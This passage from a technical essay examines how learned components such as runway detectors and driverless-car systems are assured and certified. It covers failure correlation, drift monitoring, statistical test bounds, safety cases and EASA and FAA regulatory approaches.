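In simulation, the driving system was made to ignore a parked obstacle. Without the safety layer, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With the layer, the car never hit the obstacle, but it stopped and did not complete the route. In a separate simulator, where the safety layer could send the obstacle's position to a planner, the car drove on in a significant fraction of runs. The safety layer's guarantee assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. Stopping is also an easier fallback for a car than for an aircraft in flight.

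### Why two failure rates do not simply multiply

Developers might add a second network and accept a runway only when both networks find it in the same place. If each is wrong once in 1,000 images, it is tempting to conclude that both are wrong once in a million. That is true only if their errors are independent. For failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability that both fail is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

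where ρ is the correlation between the failures.

In an invented example, glare affects 1% of images, and each of two networks fails on 10% of images with glare and 0.01% of the others, or about 0.11% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives 1.2 joint failures per million images. But even if the networks fail independently within each condition, both fail on about 100 images per million (0.01 × 0.1²), which is 83 times as many. The correlation behind this difference is only 0.09. If both networks always fail on the same images, the rate reaches about 1,100 per million, the same as for one network alone. Even when both fail, comparing their boxes can reveal the problem if the boxes are in different places, but both networks may put their boxes on the same shining taxiway.

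Groß and colleagues measured this mistake for repeated images from one classifier. Multiplying the uncertainties of successive images assumes that their errors are independent, but rain or dirt affected the whole series, so the result was highly overconfident. For ten images with an uncertainty of 7.89% each, multiplication predicts about one error in 100 billion, but the vote across ten images was wrong in 3.69% of cases. Using the largest uncertainty in the series was usually too cautious, while using the smallest tended to select estimates that were too low by chance. Their wrapper avoided assuming independence by measuring errors on whole series.

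Using different sensors and algorithms reduces shared failures more than using two similar networks, but it rarely eliminates them. Bansal and colleagues' safety layer uses the learned system's lane detection to decide how to respond to an obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. They call lane and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's output, but both use the same sensor data, so one disturbance could affect both. Their guarantee excludes such double faults. For a safety calculation, developers should measure how often the safeguards fail together, especially in conditions that are hard for both.

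### Drift and model updates

Conditions can change after release, for example when a camera lens ages or an airport builds a new taxiway. Drift detection looks for such changes by comparing groups of recent inputs with the training data, which does not require knowing the correct outputs for those inputs. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes a method that measures the statistical distance between the network's internal features for a batch of inputs and its features for the training data. One such distance, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

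The researchers corrupted traffic-sign images by increasing amounts and fitted a curve relating the distance to the classifier's error rate. Over ten sample batches, the resulting score stayed between 0 and 0.11 for traffic signs and between 0.88 and 1.00 for house numbers. This is an easy test, because a traffic-sign classifier will rarely see only house numbers. In a harder test with a person detector, the scores were 0.01 to 0.15 for everyday photographs like its training data and 0.43 to 0.47 for street scenes. The curve predicts errors only for changes similar to the corruptions used to fit it.

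A simpler warning sign is the rejection rate. If a monitor normally rejects the guidance on 5% of approaches, developers should expect about 50 rejections in 1,000 independent approaches, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 80 would be hard to explain by chance. The increase could still have a harmless cause, such as more flights in winter, so someone has to examine the rejected images. They also need to check a sample of accepted images, because drift can increase errors that the monitor does not detect.

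Retraining may correct the problem, but it also changes which inputs the model handles correctly. Guérin and colleagues therefore define the ideal monitor for one particular model. After retraining, developers have to measure the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates again, refit any monitor of the model's internal features, and recompute the wrapper's error bounds. They can reuse the old images and labels for this.

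Combining results from before and after a model update can hide a drop in performance. Suppose CUBICS has recorded 9,500 successes in 10,000 trials, and an update reduces the true success rate from 95% to 80%. After 1,000 trials of the new model, the combined estimate is still 93.6%, because CUBICS weights all trials equally. The estimate is also slow to reflect changes in the environment, even without an update. Starting a new count for each model version solves the first problem, and giving recent results more weight reduces the second, but both leave less data for each estimate.

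Hobbs and colleagues note that, with a Simplex fallback, developers can change the main controller without repeating the safety verification, because the guarantee does not depend on how that controller works. For the runway detector, this holds only if the decision module gets the aircraft's position from a source other than the detector. If the module uses the detector's boxes or scores, updating the detector also affects the safeguard.

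## What tests can show, and how a safety case uses them

Monitors, fallbacks and model updates all depend on failure rates that somebody has to measure. Suppose developers run the finished runway detector on n images that played no part in its development, and it is wrong on a share ê of them. If the images are independent draws from the conditions of operation, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far ê is likely to lie from the true error rate e:

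P( |ê − e| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small risk δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The developers need 3.69 / 0.0002, or about 18,400, images to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). Estimating it to within a tenth of a percentage point at the same confidence would take a hundred times as many images.

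The inequality holds for any detector, so it must allow for the worst case, an error rate near 50%. For an error rate near 1%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives the same precision with about 380 images. But the range then runs from zero to twice the estimate, which is too wide to be much use.

The formula holds for a detector that the developers fixed before they looked at the test images. If they test M detectors and keep the best, each one has its own chance of a flattering result, and n grows to

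n = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

or about 33,400 images for M = 20. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set only under careful control, since otherwise the guarantee is void. Even the larger n is not enough if the developers study the failures and adjust the next detector accordingly, because that detector then depends on the test images. EASA warns that such a return to the data or the training may make a new test set necessary.

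### Bounds from the training data

A generalisation bound limits the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error in operation. It can therefore give a guarantee from the training set alone, which would avoid the expense of labelling images for a separate test. EASA expects developers to provide such a bound and then to verify it on the test set.

The formula for M detectors shows why this is hard. Training picks one network out of all those its weights could describe, so M is the number of possible networks. For a network with a million 32-bit weights, M is 2^32,000,000, and limiting the gap to one percentage point requires about 111 billion images.

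Classical theory replaces the count of models with the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which a family of models can give every possible combination of labels. EASA states one version of the bound as

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

For neural networks, worst-case bounds of this kind grow at least as fast as the number of weights, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). If d is one million and there are ten million training images, the formula permits a gap of 55 percentage points. Researchers call a bound vacuous when it is too loose to exclude a useless model. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every network in the family, including those that only memorise their training images. Trained networks usually generalise far better than the bound guarantees.

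Newer bounds use more information about the particular network. For example, PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise in its weights. They are tighter when training moves the weights less from a distribution that the developers chose beforehand. The best of the newer bounds are still significantly weaker than an estimate from an ordinary test set, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could* (2026).

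*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds a network's error without using its weights. The team measures how often an image's nearest neighbours in the network's last layer have the wrong label, how often this nearest-neighbour rule disagrees with the network, and how many of the network's answers change when it is trained without a fifth of the data. The sum of the three, with a statistical margin on each, is the bound. On CIFAR-10, it came within 8.0 percentage points of the measured test error. A one-sided Hoeffding bound from CIFAR-10's 10,000 labelled test images is tighter, at only 1.2 points above the measured error. The team came within half a point using a network that others had trained on different data, but they used about 10,000 held-out labelled images to do so, which made it in effect a test-set bound.

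EASA and Daedalean studied the question together in 2020. EASA's concept paper concludes from their report that, for large models, the bounds are often too loose unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large. The paper allows for tighter bounds in future, but for now it refers developers to bounds from testing, which need a large test set.

### A bound for a real landing system

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) works through such a bound for Daedalean's system, as part of a project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It recommends using test-based bounds to measure performance and bounds based on the model's complexity to check for overfitting.

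Their example is the network that extracts the runway's geometry from the image. They divided each error by the standard deviation that the network predicted for it. For one of the six outputs, the average was 0.284. They calculated that with a million test images, the true average would lie between 0.255 and 0.313, and the risk that any of the intervals in the analysis is wrong would be one in ten million.

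The million images were assumed for the example. The measured averages came from validation data, and the team left out one runway where the errors had a clear bias. They also assumed that errors follow a bell curve, but the curve fitted worst at the extremes, where the dangerous errors are. Collecting a million frames would take 46 hours of flight at 6 frames per second, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks.

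A bigger problem is that the frames are not independent. On real approaches in the training set, errors stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 frames. A million frames then contain about as much information as 54,000 independent ones, which makes the interval more than four times as wide. Results on the excluded runway suggest that some errors last much longer than three seconds. If the network is biased at a particular runway, the bias affects every frame of every approach there, and filming more of those approaches will not average it out. A claim about unfamiliar runways therefore depends mostly on how many different runways the test includes.

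### Testing without failures

The failures that matter most should be so rare that a test contains none of them. If the failure probability is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 approaches without a failure, developers can claim a failure probability of at most one in 100. For continuous operation at a constant failure rate λ, the probability of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), and the same steps give λ ≤ 3/t.

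The limit for catastrophic failures in large aircraft is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Demonstrating that a system meets it takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years of continuous flight. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years, and a single failure in that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. This limit can apply to a landing aid. Balduzzi and colleagues classify undetected wrong guidance as catastrophic when the system lands the aircraft by itself, unless an independent monitor cross-checks it. A simulator could run through billions of hours, but the claim would then depend on how well simulated failures predict real ones.

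Two papers from 1993 argue that no other evidence fills this gap. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers the obvious alternatives. One is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, but at such low rates this requires an impossibly long record. Another is redundancy. Suppose two separately developed channels each fail once in about 32,000 hours. Engineers can demonstrate this rate with 95,000 failure-free hours per channel. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But by the formula for joint failures given earlier, a correlation of 0.00003 doubles the joint rate. To rule out such a small correlation, the engineers would have to measure joint failures directly, which again takes billions of hours.

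Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After t hours without failure, the observer's probability that the system survives another x hours is

t / (t + x)

so a thousand clean hours make the next thousand an even bet. They also examined formal proof, good development practice and experience with similar products. All of these are reasons for more confidence, but none supports a figure anywhere near 10⁻⁹. The system may in fact be that reliable; their point is that nobody could justifiably know it in advance.

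### Starting from a defensible opinion

Engineers who have designed, analysed and reviewed a system have an opinion about it before testing, but rarely a complete probability distribution over failure rates. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), requires only a limited statement that the engineers can defend. It then uses the least favourable distribution that fits the statement.

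In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo start from a probability θ that the software contains no fault of the relevant kind. Suppose it does contain one and fails at rate λ. The probability that it is faulty, survives T hours and then fails within the next F hours is

(1 − θ) · e^(−λT) · (1 − e^(−λF))

If λ is high, the software would probably have failed already, and if λ is low, it will probably not fail soon. The worst case lies in between, where the two factors containing λ multiply to at most F/(2.72 · T). Since the software survives the first T hours with a probability of at least θ, it follows that

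P(failure in the next F hours) ≤ ((1 − θ)/θ) · F / (2.72 · T)

With θ = 0.9, about 41 million failure-free hours bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini's observer needs a billion hours to reach the same conclusion. The ratio F/T also suggests that operators could introduce a system with a small fleet and commit to longer periods as the failure-free record grows.

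The gain is smaller for a stricter claim. To be 95% confident that λ itself is below 10⁻⁹, engineers who start from θ = 0.9 still need about 750 million hours. Most of the gain comes from θ. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the 41 million hours to under 4 million without any extra tests. The argument also assumes that the software and its operating conditions stay the same and that somebody notices every failure.

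Nobody could defend a high θ for a runway detector that visibly gets some images wrong, but a high θ is more plausible for a simple, verified monitor and fallback around the detector. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the approach to driverless cars, replacing prior confidence in freedom from faults with prior confidence in a low failure rate. This helped substantially when the design gave strong grounds for such confidence. They also found that some assumptions that look cautious lead to over-optimistic results.

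### 270 million driverless miles

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The figure again comes from the rule of three, applied to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has now covered about that distance. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

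Finding a comparable human crash rate takes most of the work. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo did this for an earlier 56.7 million miles. They took the company's crashes from reports that US regulators require, and estimated the human rate from police records and traffic volumes in the same cities. They restricted the human data to similar roads, weighted it by where Waymo's cars drive, and corrected for crashes that people never report.

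Chance has little influence on a result of this size. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the 270 million miles, an 82% reduction leaves 180. Random variation of about 27 crashes either way would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. An error in the human benchmark matters more. If the correct benchmark were 770 rather than 1,000, the reduction would be 77%, which is still large. The mileage is therefore strong evidence that the fleet was involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, on the kinds of road where it drove and averaged over the software it used.

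A record of 270 million miles is weak evidence about the death rate. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about three. If the true rate were also 82% lower, the expected number would be about 0.5. A single death would be unsurprising at either rate. The chance of at most one death is 21% at the human rate, and the chance of at least one is 41% at the lower rate.

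The average also hides rare situations. Fortune reported that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued its service on city streets. The company says that there were no injuries or collisions, so a count of injury crashes does not include these events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

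Software updates cause a further difficulty, because many versions of the software drove the 270 million miles. With the invented figures above, an unchanged fleet would average about 3.3 injury crashes in 5 million miles. An update that doubles the risk would raise that to six or seven, but the unchanged software would have six or more about one time in eight. In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show how the old record can still count as evidence, provided that engineers can justify their confidence that the new version is no worse. That justification has to come from evidence other than the mileage, such as regression tests or an analysis of what changed.

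### Joining partial evidence

A safety case is the usual place to combine such evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a documented, structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of artefacts that establish facts, such as test results, and the argument explains why those facts support the claim. A good case also records counter-arguments, which safety engineers call defeaters. An invented fragment for the runway detector, as an aid to a pilot, might contain these entries:

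| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misplaces the runway on at most 1 approach in 100 | 300 test approaches without such an error | Rule of three, at 95% confidence | 200 of the approaches were to the same five runways |
| The monitor rejects most misplaced boxes | Rejection rates on labelled errors | The same kinds of error occur in flight | Glare may defeat the detector and the monitor together |
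| The crew can land safely without the detector | Trials in a flight simulator | The pilots noticed the loss in time | The pilots knew that a failure was coming |

Developers can answer a counter-argument with new evidence, such as approaches to more runways, or they can narrow the claim to the five runways. If they can do neither, they have to state the remaining doubt and justify accepting it. A safety case is more than a collection of test reports because a counter-argument can undermine a correctly calculated result, as it does in the first row of the table.

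Herd and colleagues observe that industry typically neither has nor requires complete statistical evidence for a whole system, and that safety cases instead combine quantitative arguments for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. These arguments still depend on the system staying the same. Lee and colleagues note that the justification for a conventional system largely holds until the next design change. Retraining a learned component is such a change, so every claim that relied on the old weights has to be re-examined.

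Researchers are now attempting such arguments for the strictest assurance level. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses an approach called Overarching Properties, in which developers argue that the behaviour they defined is what people need, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety. An authority may not accept such an argument.

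### AMLAS and the SMIRK emergency brake

Starting from a blank page, developers can easily leave out a claim that nobody thought of. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York therefore wrote *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2021), or AMLAS, which divides the case for a learned component into six stages:

1. Scoping: derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system.
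2. Requirements: translate these into measurable performance and robustness requirements for the model.
3. Data: specify, collect and check the development, test and verification data.
4. Learning: train a model, and justify the choice of model and training method.
5. Verification: show with independent data or formal methods that the model meets its requirements.
6. Deployment: integrate the model, test it in the system, and monitor the assumptions of the earlier stages.

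Each stage has a list of documents to produce and a template for its part of the argument. Developers return to an earlier stage when they find a problem during a later one.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) applied the method in *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* and published the whole safety case with the software. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object on a collision course, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The car brakes only if the network finds one and an out-of-distribution monitor does not reject the detection. The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training images and reproduces unfamiliar ones poorly.

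In the second stage, the team required the network to find 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres. They also required that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. Meeting the first requirement does not guarantee meeting the second. If the network misses 7% of pedestrians independently in each image, it misses two or more out of five in 4.2% of sequences, over four times the permitted 1%. To meet the second requirement with independent misses, it would have to miss only about 3% per image. If misses tend to come in runs, the frame-by-frame rate is an even poorer guide to whether the car brakes in time.

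SMIRK shows that developers can complete every stage of AMLAS and that outsiders can inspect the result. The team made this manageable by choosing a minimal operational design domain. The training images, the test images and the simulated road all came from the same simulator, so the test data was almost guaranteed to represent operation, which is the hardest claim to support for a real component. A safety case for the runway detector could follow the same structure, but would need much more evidence at the data stage.

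### Putting a number on the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), hold that no single number can express how much confidence a completed safety case deserves. In their approach, the argument must first be sound, meaning that the top claim follows logically if the evidence and every step are accepted as true. Developers must then search actively for defeaters and record each one with its resolution. They record any remaining doubts in the case as consciously accepted risks.

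Assurance 2.0 does use probabilities, mostly to assess individual pieces of evidence. Good evidence is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. In the earlier invented test with ten glare images, a detector that fails on 0.5% of glare images has a 95% chance of passing all ten, and one that fails on 20% has an 11% chance. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the better detector by about nine. A certificate that both detectors would have received leaves the odds unchanged.

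Combining probabilities across a whole argument is less informative. If a claim needs ten sub-claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 40% if they are independent, and up to 50% if they are not. A large, careful case can therefore receive a lower confidence figure than a careless one with three sub-claims. This is a good reason to judge the structure of the argument before any total.

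In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) do attach numbers to claims and update them during operation. They use subjective logic, the calculus behind CUBICS, and divide the same total of successes, failures and the constant W = 2 into three shares. The share from successes is belief that the claim is true, the share from failures is disbelief, and the share from W is uncertainty.

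Their example is a traffic cone detector for a car that drives through roadworks. It found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, so the claim about its performance starts with a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add uncertainty by hand because the test data may be flawed.

In operation, a safety performance indicator checks the claim in windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half the cones within a set distance. Suppose three frames in a window are violations. Adding these ten observations to the thousands from testing would barely change the belief. Herd and Heinemann want a faster reaction, so after adding the observations they move part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the indicator's disbelief, which here is 3/12. If exactly that share moves, the belief drops from 0.955 to 0.716. Windows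 without violations then restore it gradually. They acknowledge that they depart from ordinary Bayesian updating to get a prompt warning.

This seems sensible as an alarm, and operators could use a lasting drop to trigger more supervision or retraining. It would have been useful for events like those on the Californian freeways, which injury counts leave out. The number is harder to defend as a measure of assurance confidence, because the starting belief of 0.956 is essentially the share of cones that the detector found. The formula gives the same belief whether the detector is required to find 90% or 99% of cones, even though the test would leave almost no doubt that it meets the first requirement and fails the second.

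The method also assumes that successive windows are independent. At 6 frames per second, a ten-frame window lasts 1.7 seconds, but errors in Daedalean's landing system stayed correlated for three seconds. In the simulator, the indicator also used the true position of every cone. An aircraft on approach has no such reference, so a runway detector would need a substitute, such as its disagreement with satellite navigation. The safety case would then need another claim, backed by evidence, that this disagreement rises when the detector is wrong.

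## How certification bodies assess learned components

The safety case for aircraft equipment must satisfy a certification authority, such as EASA in Europe or the FAA in the United States. Both agencies accept that the existing standards are not enough for learned components, but they are filling the gap in opposite ways. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) calls EASA's approach top-down, because the agency sets out terms and objectives before it approves any products. The FAA works bottom-up, agreeing on the evidence for one application at a time and leaving general rules for later. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for aircraft and equipment makers, which may have to certify the same product twice if the approaches remain different.

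### The W-shaped process

Conventional aircraft development follows a V. On the left side, engineers break the system's requirements down until they can write code. On the right side, they test upwards, from single pieces of code to the whole system. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean added a second V for learning, which makes a W. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) names the steps, and for the runway detector they might go like this:

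1. System requirements and design: the engineers decide how often the landing guidance may be wrong, and by how much.
2. Requirements for the learned component: they give the detector its share of that allowance, for example as a largest permitted error in pixels within the operational design domain (ODD).
3. Data management: they specify, collect, label and split the images.
4. Learning process management: they choose the type of network, the cost function and the measures of success.
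5. Training: they train the network and freeze its weights.
6. Learning process verification: they test the frozen model on the developers' computers.
7. Implementation: they convert the model into software or hardware for the aircraft.
8. Verification and integration of the converted model: they test it on the aircraft's processor, with the real camera and the rest of the system.
9. Independent verification of data and learning: people who did not do the work check steps 3 to 6.
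10. Requirements verification: the engineers check the component's requirements, and finally those of the whole system.

Testing at step 6, the middle peak of the W, helps to locate faults. If the detector misplaces a runway on the aircraft's processor but not on the developers' computers, the fault probably lies in the conversion or the integration. If it makes the same mistake on both, the engineers should look at the data and the training.

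### Levels of AI

EASA also sorts applications by how people and the AI system share the work. EASA distinguishes four levels, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes how the upper three divide further. The examples in the last column are invented:

| Level | Division of work | The runway detector's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts recorded landing images after the flight |
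| 1A | AI assists a person | Draws a box on the pilot's screen |
| 1B | AI helps a person decide | Recommends breaking off the landing |
| 2A | AI and a person cooperate, and the person oversees its actions | Steers the autopilot while the pilot supervises |
| 2B | AI and a person collaborate | Shares the landing with the pilot, each taking over tasks from the other |
| 3A | AI decides and acts, but a person can override it | Lands the aircraft while someone on the ground stands by |
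| 3B | AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Lands the aircraft alone |

These levels are separate from the assurance level, which depends on the harm a failure could cause. A box on a screen is Level 1, but it may need a high assurance level if the pilot has to rely on it in fog. A Level 3 drone that inspects an empty field may need only a low one. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

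### EASA's objectives

EASA's concept paper of March 2024 turns the steps of the W-shaped development process into numbered objectives and describes ways to meet some of them. However, Werner and colleagues point out that no regulatory guideline yet specifies which tools and methods developers should use for concepts such as the operational design domain (ODD).

Developers must define data quality requirements, including completeness and correct labels, and verify that each dataset meets them. They must also document the path from the raw data to the deployed model, so that an auditor can trace the cause of an anomaly. Tools that process the data may need qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is reliable enough for its use. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. In LARD 2.0, for example, a detector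 located the threshold stripes used to correct the labels. The detector might not need qualification if people checked every corner it produced, but it probably would if they checked only a sample.

For training, developers must define performance measures and evaluate the model against them on independent data. They must also identify the training hardware and software, and they must qualify this environment if they want to cite its reliability as evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the preferred approach is to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen model. This is sensible because a frozen model is easier to examine than training software, which is large and changes often.

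Developers must supply the quantified bound on generalisation discussed earlier, which in practice comes from a large test set. They must also show that the component is robust to small disturbances and adverse conditions.

When implementing the model, developers must document every change between the trained model and the version on the aircraft, and show that none degrades the model's behaviour. Equal error rates are not enough to show this. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers compress the runway detector's weights from 32 bits to 8, and that both versions are wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images. If they share only 70 of those errors, the compression has removed 30 errors and introduced 30 new ones, which could all be on images taken close to the ground. Comparing the two versions image by image would reveal this. If the processor or software later changes, developers must analyse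 the effects of that change, because the earlier certification does not automatically apply.

EASA initially accepts only offline supervised learning, and it excludes learned components that include items at assurance level A or B. Developers cannot claim a lower level merely because the model is a small part of a larger system. EASA would therefore not yet accept a learned runway detector if an automatic landing system relied on it alone. Designers might assign the detector a lower level if an independent monitor caught its errors, but the monitor would then have to meet the stricter requirements.

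### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA applies the paper's objectives to individual products through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the ordinary rules do not cover. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that certification projects were already using the first two concept papers in this way.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA presents them as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Organisations would have to assess risks before seeking authorisation, define measurable performance indicators,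 and detect deviations in service. They could not let a model learn during operation, so developers would retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change.

EASA's first proposal is general. A second, planned for 2026, is to connect it to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

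EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA (2026) calls this the final concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

mefby's unsigned blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters. For Level 3, these chapters describe two substitutes for a person who watches continuously. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the AI. Both depend on a mechanism that recognises when the AI is wrong, and the monitors tested on runway images did this poorly.

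The same chapters would lower the required assurance level by one for a system that makes flying safer overall. According to mefby, this would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. The idea has some merit, since refusing a useful warning system can also lead to deaths. But the benefit depends on the failure rate. A landing aid that prevents ten accidents is clearly worth having if it causes one, but barely worth having if it causes nine. A lower assurance level means less evidence about that rate, so the board would need evidence of the benefit that does not rely on the assurance work it would waive.

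### Have the first approvals come?

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that the first uses would likely be runway-overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection. Ducoffe's braking-distance networks were intended for this kind of overrun warning system. Overrun warning is a plausible place to start because such a network has few inputs and engineers can compare it with a physical model.

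It is unclear whether EASA has granted any such approval. Its September 2026 account of its AI work lists concept papers, the NPA and research projects, but no approved product. The list covers recent publications and activities rather than certificates, so it could omit an approval, but EASA would probably have mentioned a first one.

### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

Aviation authorities usually leave the details to an industry standard and then accept it as a way of complying with their rules, as they did with DO-178C for software. For machine learning, the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. Its draft standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

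The draft uses the W-shaped process and treats the learned component as a unit between the system and its individual software and hardware items. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, the component can contain several items, such as an image-processing program and a chip that runs the network, or form part of a single item. Either way, the existing standards still govern the items. Meeting those standards cannot show that the model kept its performance when developers split it among several items, so developers also have to check the component after integration.

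The first issue of the standard covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It applies to aircraft and air traffic control, but excludes assurance levels A and B. The committee, which includes the authorities, could not agree on guidance for those levels. The issue also leaves out cybersecurity and human factors. EASA's proposed rules include unsupervised learning, so developers who use it would have no matching standard to follow in meeting those rules.

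The committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 had produced about 1,800 comments, and a public consultation followed that August. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. The committee's undated page on the EUROCAE website, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The target has therefore slipped by six months, and the standard does not appear to have been published yet. The supporting information and worked use cases are planned for June 2027, so the first developers to apply the standard may have to work without them.

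### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level network

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. The roadmap tells developers to use existing processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with narrow functions whose failure would do little harm. It also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The first approvals are to cover only learned AI.

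When existing rules do not cover part of a design, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record the problem and the agreed way of showing compliance. Collins Aerospace used an issue paper for Recommended Cruise Level, a function that suggests the best altitude to the pilot. The existing algorithm for this function needed a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network.

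Collins and the FAA chose this function because its failure would do little harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the software is only at level D. This let them work out what evidence a neural network requires with little risk to a flight.

Collins first submitted a white paper that described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain (ODD). It explained where the training data came from, how the team prepared it, and which training tools and settings they used. It also gave test results to show that the trained network met its accuracy and reliability requirements and the criteria for the advisory function.

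The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved an issue paper that records the agreement. The paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, the FAA did not relax the requirements for it.

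The case shows that a neural network can fit into the existing process, but it was easy in two respects. First, the lack of a trace from requirements to weights does not prevent compliance at level D, as Dmitriev and colleagues had argued. Second, the older algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any combination of inputs, so the developers did not need people to label examples. A runway detector that steers an aircraft has neither advantage. The issue paper establishes how to show compliance but does not certify a particular product. Cofer, one of the three writers who describe the case, works for Collins.

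### Evidence about the process or about the model

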